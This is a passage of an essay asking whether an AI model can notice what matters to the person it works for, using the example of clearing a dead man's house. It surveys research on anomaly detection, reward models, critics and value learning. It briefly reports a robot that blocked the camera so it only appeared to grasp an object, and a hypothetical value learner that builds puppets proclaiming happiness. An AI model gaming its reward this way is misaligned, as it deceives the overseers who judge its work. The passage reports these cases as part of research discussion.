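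The advantage shrinks much more when the detector has to ignore harmless changes. A test for exact uniformity is allowed to raise an alarm at any departure. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* considers a tester that must accept small departures and reject large ones. If the departures it must accept are up to half as large as those it must reject, the number of observations needed grows from about √n to about n/log n, where n is the number of possible outcomes. For a million outcomes, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from 1,000 observations to about 72,000. An assistant has this harder task, because every house differs from the average in ways that nobody minds.

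Describing things in more detail also increases the number of observations needed. If each object has 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is chipped or handwritten, there are 2^100 possible combinations, and testing for any departure from uniformity would take about 2^50 observations, or a thousand trillion. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduce this number by fixing in advance which differences count. In their example, doctors use the medical features of patients with a disease to test whether some simple rule picks out a group that is overrepresented among them. If d is the VC dimension of the permitted rules, which measures how flexible they are, about d/ε² observations are enough. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000.

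This saves work, but someone has to choose the rules. A tester that checks only for differences in material and price will miss a change in the handwriting on the envelopes.

### Signals too weak to find one by one

A third kind of detection looks for a few weak signals among many measurements. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the example of the early stages of a biological attack. In a few places, slightly more people than usual have a certain symptom, but the rise isn't convincing in any single place. The authorities want to detect the attack before it is.

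Suppose there are a million measurements. Most are pure noise, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but a thousand also contain a signal that adds 2. Noise alone pushes about 45 in every thousand measurements above 1.7, so a value of 2 is not unusual. Noise alone also puts 32 measurements above 4, give or take 6. The signals bring that total to roughly 54, far too many to be chance. But nobody can tell which of the 54 contain signals, and the other 977 or so signals are mixed in with almost a million values below 4.

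Donoho and Jin's method, higher criticism, develops an idea from the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until someone points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed scoring the whole body of tests by

HC(α) = √n × (fraction of tests significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

where α is the fraction that would be significant by chance. The psychologist's score is −0.43, and Tukey suggested that only a score of 2 or more would mean anything. Donoho and Jin take the highest score over a range of levels, because they don't know in advance where the excess will be. For weak signals, the best place to look is often at about twice the signal's size, where signals are rare but noise is rarer still.

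They also describe how strong the signals must be. Suppose a fraction n^(−β) of n measurements contain a signal, with β between 1/2 and 1, and each signal has size √(2r ln n) standard deviations. As n grows, whether each task is possible depends on r. Jin and Ke (2014) set out the limits for independent noise in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*. The last column applies these limits to a million measurements with β = 0.6, which gives about 250 signals.

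| Task | Requirement | Size of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Tell that there are signals | r > β − 1/2 if β ≤ 3/4; r > (1 − √(1 − β))² if β > 3/4 | 1.7 |
| Pick out most of them | r > β | 4.1 |
| Pick out all of them without error | r > (1 + √(1 − β))² | 8.6 |

Higher criticism reaches the detection limit without knowing how many signals there are or how strong they are. When the signals have a size between 1.7 and 4.1, their presence can be detected in principle, but no method can locate most of them.

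These limits describe what happens as n grows without bound, and Donoho and Jin warn that close to the boundary the samples required can be enormous. With a million measurements and 250 signals of size 1.7, the excess above any cutoff would be smaller than the ordinary chance variation. Signals of size 2.7 would be clearly detectable, because about 17 of them would exceed 4.2, along with about 13 noise values. Detection is still easier than finding the signals individually, which is also harder in practice than the table suggests. A cutoff of 4.1 catches only half the signals of size 4.1, along with about 20 false alarms, and catching nine in ten with that cutoff takes signals of about 5.4.

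This method depends on knowing how much the noise varies. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, about 70 measurements would exceed 4 without any signals, more than the 54 in the earlier example. A 5% error in estimating the normal variation would therefore produce a convincing false discovery.

Real data show the same sensitivity. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, compared the activity of 3,571 genes in two kinds of leukemia. When they assumed normally distributed noise, the chance of getting such a high score without any real difference was about 1 in 20,000. When they instead estimated the noise by repeatedly shuffling the data, the chance was 200 times higher, about 1 in 100. They still concluded that there were real differences.

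### A drawer with something in it

The assistant already knows that a few things in the house matter, but it needs to know which ones. Although it doesn't have to decide what to do with the objects it flags, flagging the right ones is closer to picking out the signals, in the terms of the table above, than to telling that there are some. Being able to tell that some of a million measurements contain signals therefore gives little direct support to the claim that value questions are easy to detect.

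It would help if the assistant could ask about groups of things. Suppose forty things in a drawer each look slightly more personal than what such a drawer usually holds, but none is striking enough to justify a question on its own. The assistant could ask the daughter to look through the whole drawer. This would interrupt her once, for perhaps ten minutes, and the assistant wouldn't need to work out which of the things prompted the request. But it would still need to know what a drawer of rubbish normally looks like, and which differences make a thing look personal.

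The mechanic has another advantage. Engineers designed the engine to run smoothly, and thousands of similar engines have done so, so running normally means running well, and most departures from normal are bad. Codewords are similar, because the sender only means to send valid ones. The usual state of a house has no such connection with what the daughter wants. If most families throw away old letters, an assistant that watched for departures from common practice would see nothing wrong as the letters went into the lorry.

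### What counts as unusual depends on the description

Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from a reference pattern, without having to explain the departure. A natural method is to train a model on ordinary examples, then flag new examples to which it assigns low probability. Since a measurement can take infinitely many values, the model estimates probability density, which is probability per unit of the scale.

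This failed in a surprising way on images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures like those they were trained on. A detector that flags low-density images would not have flagged the house numbers.

Density can mislead even when a model has learned it correctly, although some researchers blamed the models for learning badly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the all-zero image would have the highest density. Yet nearly every image would lie about 55 units from it, and images close to it would almost never occur. A detector might instead flag images whose density is far from the typical value, but this can also fail.

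*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the problem would remain even if the model were perfect, because density depends on how we describe things. Suppose that 1% of the objects in the house weigh between 1 and 2 grams, and 10% weigh between 1 and 2 kilograms. Measured per gram, the light objects have a density of 1% and the heavy ones a density of 0.01%, so the heavy ones look unusual. But if the assistant records how many doublings of one gram it takes to reach an object's weight, both ranges are one doubling wide. The densities are then 1% and 10% per doubling, so the light objects look unusual, even though both descriptions contain the same information.

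Replacing a measurement x with f(x) divides the density at each point by the absolute value of f's slope there. Le Lan and Dinh can give every point almost any density they like by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. They also prove that, with two or more measurements per object, someone can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the distribution as a whole. So insisting on a standard, well-understood distribution isn't enough.

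One of their examples is an image made mostly of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. People would call the white pixels anomalous. But the black pixels are spread over many slightly different shades, while the white ones all fall within a tiny range of color, so the two groups have the same density. A perfect density model flags neither group, only a particular dark gray that most people would struggle to tell from black.

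Researchers distinguish a semantic anomaly, such as a cat among pictures of dogs, from an unusual texture or lighting. Le Lan and Dinh argue that describing objects only by their relevant, meaningful features doesn't remove the difficulty, because those features can be stretched and squeezed too. Categories involve a similar choice about where to draw the lines. If the assistant's list has one entry for "paper", the letters belong to the largest category in the house. If it has an entry for "letters to him from a woman called Ruth", they are the only such bundle the assistant has ever seen. Someone who knows which distinctions matter can draw the lines in the right places, but those places can't be worked out from the frequencies.

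Le Lan and Dinh find a different remedy more promising: comparing two densities, one for ordinary things and one for the anomalies the detector should find. Changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But someone must say in advance what the anomalies are like. For the assistant, this means having some idea of how what matters to people differs from what doesn't.

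### Learning from ordinary examples alone

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as road conditions new to a self-driving car. The detector trains only on familiar examples, then must pick out the unfamiliar ones from a mixture of both. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that this task cannot be learned in several settings, but they also found that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice.

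Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out more precisely what a detector must assume. No detector can be perfect if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look exactly alike. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that ruling out this overlap isn't enough to make the task learnable, even for a learner that can take as many examples as it wants. Infinitely many boundaries would fit any finite set of familiar examples equally well.

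The task does become learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The learner can then accept inputs that are close enough to its examples and reject the rest. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, the learner can calculate beforehand how many examples it will need. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have properties like these.

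If we trained the assistant on the rubbish from a thousand house clearances and told it to flag anything different, it would flag the hair clip only if the clip were unlike everything those families threw away. But many of them threw away hair clips, and some threw away bundles of old letters that looked just like these. Perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as they do here. A description that mentioned the wedding photograph could reduce the overlap, but only if someone thought to mention the photograph.

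### Old letters and a rare bottle cap

The letters are ordinary by most measures. They are paper in a house full of paper, and the man kept them in a shoebox like several others, but they may be what the daughter would most regret losing. At the back of the same cupboard is a bottle cap from a brewery that closed after one summer. It may be the only one of its kind in the county, so any detector that compares it with the contents of other houses will flag it, even though the daughter may not care about it.

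Suppose the assistant relies on rarity and flags the 60 most unusual of the 1,200 things, and that 12 of the 1,200 matter. If rarity has nothing to do with importance, the 60 will include an average of 0.6 of the 12, which is no better than choosing at random. If the unusual things are five times as likely to matter as the others, the 60 will include an average of 2.5. The assistant would then ask 60 questions and still throw away, on average, more than nine things that mattered.

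The letters would stand out against a different reference: how people treat paper they don't care about. Most people get rid of bank statements after a few years, but this man kept the letters for half a century, tied them with a ribbon and took them with him through four changes of address. An assistant that looked for signs of care could flag the bundle without reading a word of it or knowing anything about the daughter.

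Such an assistant would be using its knowledge that people tend to look after what they value and that children often care about what their parents treasured. This is much less than a full account of what the daughter wants, and it is the same from one house to the next. But it connects being unusual with being important, and the assistant couldn't have learned it by counting how often each kind of object turns up. It also leaves gaps, because the man may have looked after the bottle cap just as carefully, and he put the mug he used every morning in the sink with the others.

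## Can a critic judge well what it could not do itself?

A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to make soup. If the same is true of values, an assistant that could never work out what the daughter wants done with her father's letters might still recognize that burning them is a serious step. Some learning programs consist of a critic and an actor, and researchers have measured how well language models judge answers compared with how well they produce them.

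### A critic that predicts reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In an actor-critic program, one part, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, estimates V(s), the total reward the actor can expect from situation s onwards if it keeps behaving as it does now. Later rewards count for less in that total, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9.

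When the actor takes an action, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s'. The critic now has a better-informed estimate of what s was worth, r + γV(s'). The difference from its old estimate is the error

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s).

Suppose the critic estimates V(s) at 5, the action brings no immediate reward, and V(s') is 3. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3, so the result was worse than the critic estimated. The critic lowers its estimate of s, to 4.77 if it moves by a tenth of the error. The actor becomes less likely to repeat the action.

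The actor can't learn from the error what to do instead. Suppose it had three equally likely actions to choose from and took the first. Under a common update rule with a step size of 0.5, an error of −2.3 lowers the chance of the first action from 33% to 14% and raises the chance of each of the others to 43%. Those two rise equally because the error contains no information about which of them would have been better, and the actor can learn that only from further trials.

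So the critic can judge without knowing how to act, because it needs only one number for each situation. But everything it learns comes from r, which someone else supplies. In *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (1983), Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson trained an early program of this kind to balance a pole on a moving cart. They sent it −1 when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track, and 0 the rest of the time. The critic learned to recognize a dangerous tilt well before a fall, but it didn't have to discover that falling was bad, because the designers had put that into the reward.

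Suppose an actor-critic program clears the dead man's study and earns 1 point for each drawer it empties. The critic's estimate for the room is 5 points. The program throws away a drawer of letters and earns 1 point, and the critic's estimate for the room is now 4.5. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 5 = 0.05, which means the result was slightly better than expected. More training would make the critic better at predicting emptied drawers. The daughter's regret would affect it only if someone turned that regret into a negative reward, and she can't complain about the loss of letters she didn't know existed.

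### Learning the standard from people's choices

Developers often can't write down a reward for what they want, so they train a second model to predict people's judgments and use its output as the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. People could judge this without knowing which joints the robot should bend or when. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot to do backflips.

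Such a reward model gives each candidate a score R. It predicts that a person will prefer A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores. Developers of language models use the same method with pairs of written answers.

A reward model is a better analogy for a value detector than the critic in the study, because its standard comes from people. But it learns only from the differences between the candidates it sees, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of 2 and 1. When the daughter compares two plans for clearing the house, her choice can show that she prefers the one that keeps the piano, but it contains no information about the letters if both plans throw them away without mentioning them.

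People can also reward only what they can see. According to OpenAI's account of the 2017 project, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

### Critics that write down what is wrong

A reward model gives a score without reasons. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. Their paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), reports that people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. It also distinguishes between producing a good answer, telling a good answer from a bad one, and explaining what is wrong with the bad one. The measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. This is mildly encouraging for detection,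 because an assistant that can tell a bad plan from a good one can stop and ask even if it can't explain the fault.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them as a reviewer would, so the model could learn from cases with known answers. For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than paid reviewers. But it reported some bugs that weren't there, and people working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone while reporting fewer false ones.

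Both systems are now several generations old. In each study, the critic received finished work and something to check it against, either the passage being summarized or a description of the programming task.

### How much easier is judging?

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system judges answers and how well it produces them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured it with 14 open models and GPT-4o on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model solved the problems and judged all the other models' solutions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers recorded how often each model accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones.

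Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, but the strength of this link depended on the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, stronger solvers were hardly better judges, while on medium ones the two abilities rose together. Zhou and colleagues describe the relationship on hard problems as "threshold-limited". A model can therefore judge some work it couldn't do, but the two abilities are far from independent.

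The mistakes of strong models were also harder to catch than those of weak ones. To see what this does, let p be the share of a model's answers that are right. If a judge accepts a fraction T of the right answers and rejects a fraction N of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)(1 − N)).

Suppose a weak model is right half the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right. Suppose a stronger model is right 80% of the time, and the judge still accepts 90% of its right answers but rejects only 40% of its wrong ones. Then 86% of the accepted answers are right. Filtering has reduced the gap between the models from 30 points to 11. These figures are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in practice. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma models,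 with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the gap between them shrank by 75.7%.

When an assistant checks its own plans, its critic is likely to miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes as the plans improve.

Judging an answer can take less information than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts by training them on paraphrases of each one. One such fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. After each round of training, they asked the models to name the cure and to say whether a given drug was the cure. All the models learned to recognize the right answer before they could supply it, and at some points they recognized answers well above chance while producing almost none. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers much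 faster than the ability to recognize them.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in frontier models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about past stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither recall nor recognize the least documented results. They could recognize but not recall results that were somewhat better documented, and could do both for well-documented ones.

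Perhaps an assistant that has read a few of the daughter's emails could answer "Would she want to keep letters from Ruth?" but not yet "Whose letters would she want to keep?" The first question would then require knowing less about her, although someone has to think of asking about Ruth.

A judge's score also depends on which wrong answers it has to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that rejecting "The capital of France is Banana" is much easier than rejecting "The capital of France is London", so a test with silly alternatives makes a judge look better than it is. They also subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the more common answer. In the house example, that correction would be large, because a judge that answered "doesn't matter" about all 1,200 things would be right 99% of the time.

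One of their findings is less encouraging for an assistant that works for someone over many months. When they changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Nothing in the new training material stated that the old answer was wrong. If preferences behave like facts here, an assistant that learned in March that its user was keeping the piano, and in June that the user had decided to sell it, might plan the sale correctly but not object to a plan that keeps the piano.

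### Words on a list and words left off it

Judging whether one item belongs to a set is different from producing the complete set. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has at least eight letters". In one version, the model had to list every word that satisfied the rule. In the other, it answered yes or no about each word separately. Both versions gave the model the words, and the rule required no knowledge of the world, so the comparison isolates the work of assembling the set.

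They scored both versions with F1, which penalizes wrong inclusions and omissions alike. If five words satisfy the rule and a model lists four words, two of them correct, its F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 5), or 0.44. A perfect list scores 1. The table gives results for four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the word task and on a similar task that uses whole numbers and rules such as "is prime".

| Parameters | Words, judged singly | Words, listed | Numbers, judged singly | Numbers, listed |
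|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Larger models were better at both tasks, but models of every size were worse at listing. Part of the gap came from the answer format, since models did somewhat better when they could tick boxes. The models did understand the rule. When asked to write a short program that tests a word against it, they produced programs with an F1 of about 0.99.

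All these models answered without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, its gap between judging and listing on the word lists fell from 0.26 to 0.01. So the gap almost disappears for a current reasoning model with a compact rule to apply.

No compact rule was available in their experiment on code. Models read short descriptions of what a program should do and wrote test suites, which run the program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Qwen models judged individual programs with an F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, but their suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs because the models had invented requirements or worked out the wrong expected output. Reasoning helped less here. It reduced the gap from 0.27 to 0.10 for Anthropic's Opus and had no effect for GPT-5.1.

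"Keep whatever the daughter would miss" is a prose description, like those in the code experiment, and nobody has a short program that tests for it. The assistant would therefore do better to go through the house, picking up and considering each object, than to write down at the front door what she might want. The objects in the house correspond to the words on the list.

Another difficulty in reviewing someone else's list is noticing what is missing. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys and had models look for them. The models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones, but this ratio overstates the difference because the models also reported faults in keys that had none. After subtracting these false alarms, detection was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, a ratio of about three to one. The plausible range for the 9 runs from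 −1 to 20, so it is possible that the models could not detect omissions at all.

A reviewer can challenge any item on a list, but to notice a missing item, they have to think of it independently, which is the work the list's author failed to do. In a deployed system with 43,227 scored items, missing answers outnumbered wrongly included ones by ten to one, though that count depends on someone's judgment of what belonged.

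A model trained on a critic's judgments also learns from the critic's omissions. When Chen and colleagues used model-written answer keys as the reward for training another model, its accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with complete keys, even though the model-written keys included 93% of the right answers. If the daughter's list of things to keep leaves out the hair clip, an assistant trained on it learns that throwing away hair clips is fine.

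### When fixing is easier than finding

Some experiments suggest that noticing a mistake can be harder than fixing it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2024), Gladys Tyen and colleagues gave models step-by-step solutions to puzzles such as sorting words or keeping track of swapped objects. The best model, GPT-4, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only slightly more than half the time. But models that were told where the mistake was could often redo the solution correctly from that point. Jie Huang and colleagues reported something similar in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). When they told models to review their own answers without outside information, accuracy tended to fall because the models replaced right answers with wrong ones.

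Those scores are out of date because they come from models that answered without extended reasoning. Later reasoning models regularly catch and fix their own mistakes as they work toward an answer. But the experiments show that noticing a problem isn't inherently easier than solving it, since correcting a mistake may be routine once someone has pointed out the faulty step.

Chen and colleagues found a more recent example in the faulty test suites. Models could not repair their own suites, but when the researchers ran a program known to be correct and copied its outputs into one model's suites, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs, so the model had been good at choosing what to test but had lacked a reliable answer to compare with.

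The letters could easily be a case of this kind. Once an assistant knows the letters matter, it can easily work out that it should put them aside and telephone the daughter. But an assistant may fail to notice them, because the shoebox looks like the six others it has already emptied.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge work that, unlike puzzles and code, has no right answer. They asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

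The researchers themselves often disagreed at first. Each scored proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterwards for judgments they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time.

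The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this score is hard to distinguish from guessing, and nearly all the other models scored within the range that guessing would produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led general tests of agents at the time, scored near chance. Baig and colleagues point out that it is difficult to rank the models with so few pairs. They think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

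Some of the difference may come from the test. The researchers talked to each other before settling on a score, whereas the models judged alone. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* doubted that the setup gave enough resources for a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals addressed the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. A critic that has learned to check work against instructions could easily make that mistake.

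Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and the scoring. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems, each with a numerical score. The models designed a series of experiments for each problem, and a separate program wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Each Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

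Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models' study designs and research questions with those in a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

This doesn't show that models have no sense of what matters. Even researchers with long careers disagree about which safety proposals are worthwhile, while far more people know that a daughter may want her father's letters. Almost anyone would recognize some of the value questions in the house, but others, like the hair clip, depend on one family's history. The research results suggest that models can get better at carrying out a set task very quickly without getting much better at choosing the task, so improvement in carrying out tasks is poor evidence of improvement in choosing them.

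### What a perfect checker leaves out

A theorem in *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this. It concerns a machine that generates mathematical statements and can use a perfect proof checker to test whether any statement is valid. Every statement is false or unprovable, valid but trivial, or valid and valuable. The machine learns which statements are valuable only from examples, which represent the published literature.

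One example of a valid triviality is an identity, produced by a short script, involving the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function. A computer verified it at once, but its content is just 1 + 1 = 2.

They prove that "the verifier is not taste". Suppose the aim is to learn, eventually, to produce all the remaining valuable statements and nothing else. Apart from showing which statements are valid, the checker does not enlarge the range of cases where this is possible. This is because, when two theories of what is valuable agree about what is valid, the checker gives the same answer to every query whichever theory is right, so no number of queries can distinguish them.

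The checker is still useful because a machine that has one can generate every valid statement it hasn't seen, which includes everything valuable and nothing false. In Li and colleagues' account, the machine's unavoidable errors are then trivial statements instead of false ones.

They also work out how many trivialities a machine must produce to find valuable statements that the literature lacks. In the hardest family of cases they construct, the literature contains a fraction α of everything valuable. A machine that produces only finitely many trivialities can guarantee to cover at most α/2 of what is valuable, while one that is allowed to keep producing them can reach 1 − α/2. If α is 0.2, these figures are 10% and 90%. To reach the higher figure, the machine must keep producing trivialities forever, though they can become very rare, for example 1,000 in the first million statements.

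The theorem concerns an endless process, so it doesn't give the number of questions needed for a house with 1,200 things. It does make the false alarms from the assistant's detector look less wasteful. When the assistant asks about a bottle cap and the daughter says it's rubbish, it gets an example of a thing that doesn't matter, which no proof checker could supply. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that having examples of both valuable and worthless things removes the barrier to learning in every case of this type. An assistant that asked only when it was nearly certain would collect very few examples of worthless things.

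### The voicemail greeting

Besides emptying the house, the assistant has forty errands, and one of them is to cancel the dead man's phone contract. When it does, the phone company deletes his voicemail greeting, the daughter's only recording of his voice.

A current language model would certainly answer yes if asked whether a bereaved daughter would mind losing the only recording of her father's voice. It might be no better than anyone else at deciding what she should do with the recording, so the critic analogy holds there. But the question already includes both the thing to judge (the loss of the recording) and the standard to judge it by (whether she would mind), while the errand on the list includes neither.

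The assistant could put all forty errands to its critic before doing any of them, which takes only computing time and doesn't disturb the daughter. It could also ask the critic what she might mind about each errand. The critic would then have to produce a list, with no compact rule for what belongs on it, and a missing item is much harder to notice than a wrong one. A reviewer who reads "she may want to keep the phone number" and "there may be a cancellation fee" will find both points sensible and see nothing to object to.

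The errand would be easier to judge correctly if it were described as "cancel the phone contract and delete the greeting in his voice" rather than "cancel the phone contract, saving £18 a month", which is easy to approve. But cancelling a phone contract has hundreds of consequences, most of which nobody would ever write down. Whoever wrote the better description had already picked out the greeting as the one worth mentioning.

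## Does noticing what matters already require knowing what people care about?

Whoever added the voicemail greeting to the description of the errand knew that a dead man's voice was worth mentioning and that the contract's reference number was not. The main objection to easy detection generalizes from cases like this:

1. Every choice differs from its alternatives in countless ways.
2. Only some of those differences matter.
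3. Nothing except the principal's concerns marks which ones matter.
4. So a detector that picks out the differences that matter must already represent those concerns.

If the assistant puts the shoebox of letters in the lorry, the lorry weighs 300 grams more, the dust on the shelf settles differently and some paper ends up four miles further west. The daughter also loses everything Ruth wrote to her father. A list of the physical changes could run to thousands of entries, and nothing in it would show that the letters are what the assistant should ask about.

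The first two premises are hard to deny, but the third has two readings. It may mean that nothing else determines which differences matter to the daughter, which is true almost by definition. It may also mean that nothing else indicates which differences matter, which is false. The ribbon around the letters is a sign that someone valued them, just as a red cap with white spots is a sign of a poisonous mushroom, even to a person who knows no chemistry.

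The argument needs the second reading, because a detector can work from indications. But somebody had to discover that such mushrooms make people ill, and a detector likewise has to get the link between ribbons and things people cared about from somewhere. So the objection still holds in a weaker form, because that link has to come from some knowledge of what people care about, though perhaps not from knowledge of what this daughter cares about.

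### Weeks of questions about the wind

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that learns what to value from examples that people have rated. Real happy people get high ratings and real cases of pointless suffering get low ones. The simplest pattern that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, so the system might build puppets that proclaim happiness. The programmers could easily have left out a low-rated example of a happy-looking puppet because the point seemed too obvious. To be safe, the system would have to notice that its examples don't settle whether the human-shaped things need brains, and ask.

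Soares imagines the system asking about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second. It doesn't ask about brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than whether someone is standing on a mountain, but this may not be obvious to the system.

The happy people in the examples all had brains, but they also all lived on Earth and weighed less than a ton. Suppose that 10,000 features never vary across the examples. If the system asks about them in random order, at 20 questions a day, it would take about 250 days on average to ask about brains.

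Soares allows that there may be a compact criterion for finding the ambiguities that matter. One candidate is for the system to ask only about features that its plan would change. The puppets would live on Earth, as people do, so the system would not ask about location, but they would have no brains, so it would ask about brains. This rule requires no knowledge of values and might reduce 10,000 questions to a few hundred. But the puppets would also lack fingerprints and an appendix, and the rule gives no reason to ask about brains first. It helps even less in the house, where throwing away a letter and throwing away a newspaper are the same kind of change.

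Soares also cites research by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues on how people learn concepts from few examples. A child who has heard three horses called "horse" takes the word to mean all horses, rather than all animals or all horses except Clydesdales. If the word meant "animal", it would be a suspicious coincidence for three random examples all to be horses. "All horses except Clydesdales" is an unlikely meaning for a common word because it isn't a natural category.

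The same reasoning could tell the assistant what to ask about. Suppose the daughter first requests a birthday card, a postcard and a recipe, all handwritten by relatives. The house contains 400 paper items, of which 40 are handwritten, including 30 by relatives. The assistant starts with three equally likely hypotheses and treats her requests as a random sample of what she wants.

| What she wants | Chance of drawing those three things | Probability afterwards |
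|---|---|---|
| Everything made of paper | 1 in 64,000,000 | 0.03% |
| Everything handwritten | 1 in 64,000 | 30% |
| Everything handwritten by a relative | 1 in 27,000 | 70% |

All three hypotheses imply that the daughter wants the other letters from relatives, so the assistant keeps them without asking. There is a 0.03% chance that she wants a newspaper, which is too low to justify a question. But Ruth was not a relative, so there is a 30% chance that the daughter wants Ruth's letters, and the assistant should ask. It found this question about values by looking for a case where its hypotheses disagree, without being told that Ruth mattered.

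Much depended on the choice of the three hypotheses, though. They didn't include "everything that weighs an even number of grams", which might have fitted the requests equally well, or anything that would cover the hair clip. According to this reply, a detector doesn't need to know the particular principal's concerns in advance, but the reply still assumes that the detector has some idea of what sorts of concerns people have.

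Soares also suggests that a system with a good enough model of people may already have enough information to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes, if it considers the right question. This reply accepts all four steps of the objection but denies that the conclusion is a problem, since a capable system will have the knowledge anyway. Any current language model could answer the question about brains, but as with the voicemail greeting, the difficulty is getting it to consider the question unprompted.

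### Meno's question

Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written about 2,400 years ago, raises the worry that searching for something requires already knowing what it is. Socrates questions Meno about virtue until Meno can no longer say what it is. Socrates says he doesn't know either and proposes that they look for the answer together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody can inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

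The assistant seems to face the same dilemma. If it knows what the daughter cares about, it doesn't need to ask her, and if it doesn't know, it can't tell what to ask about.

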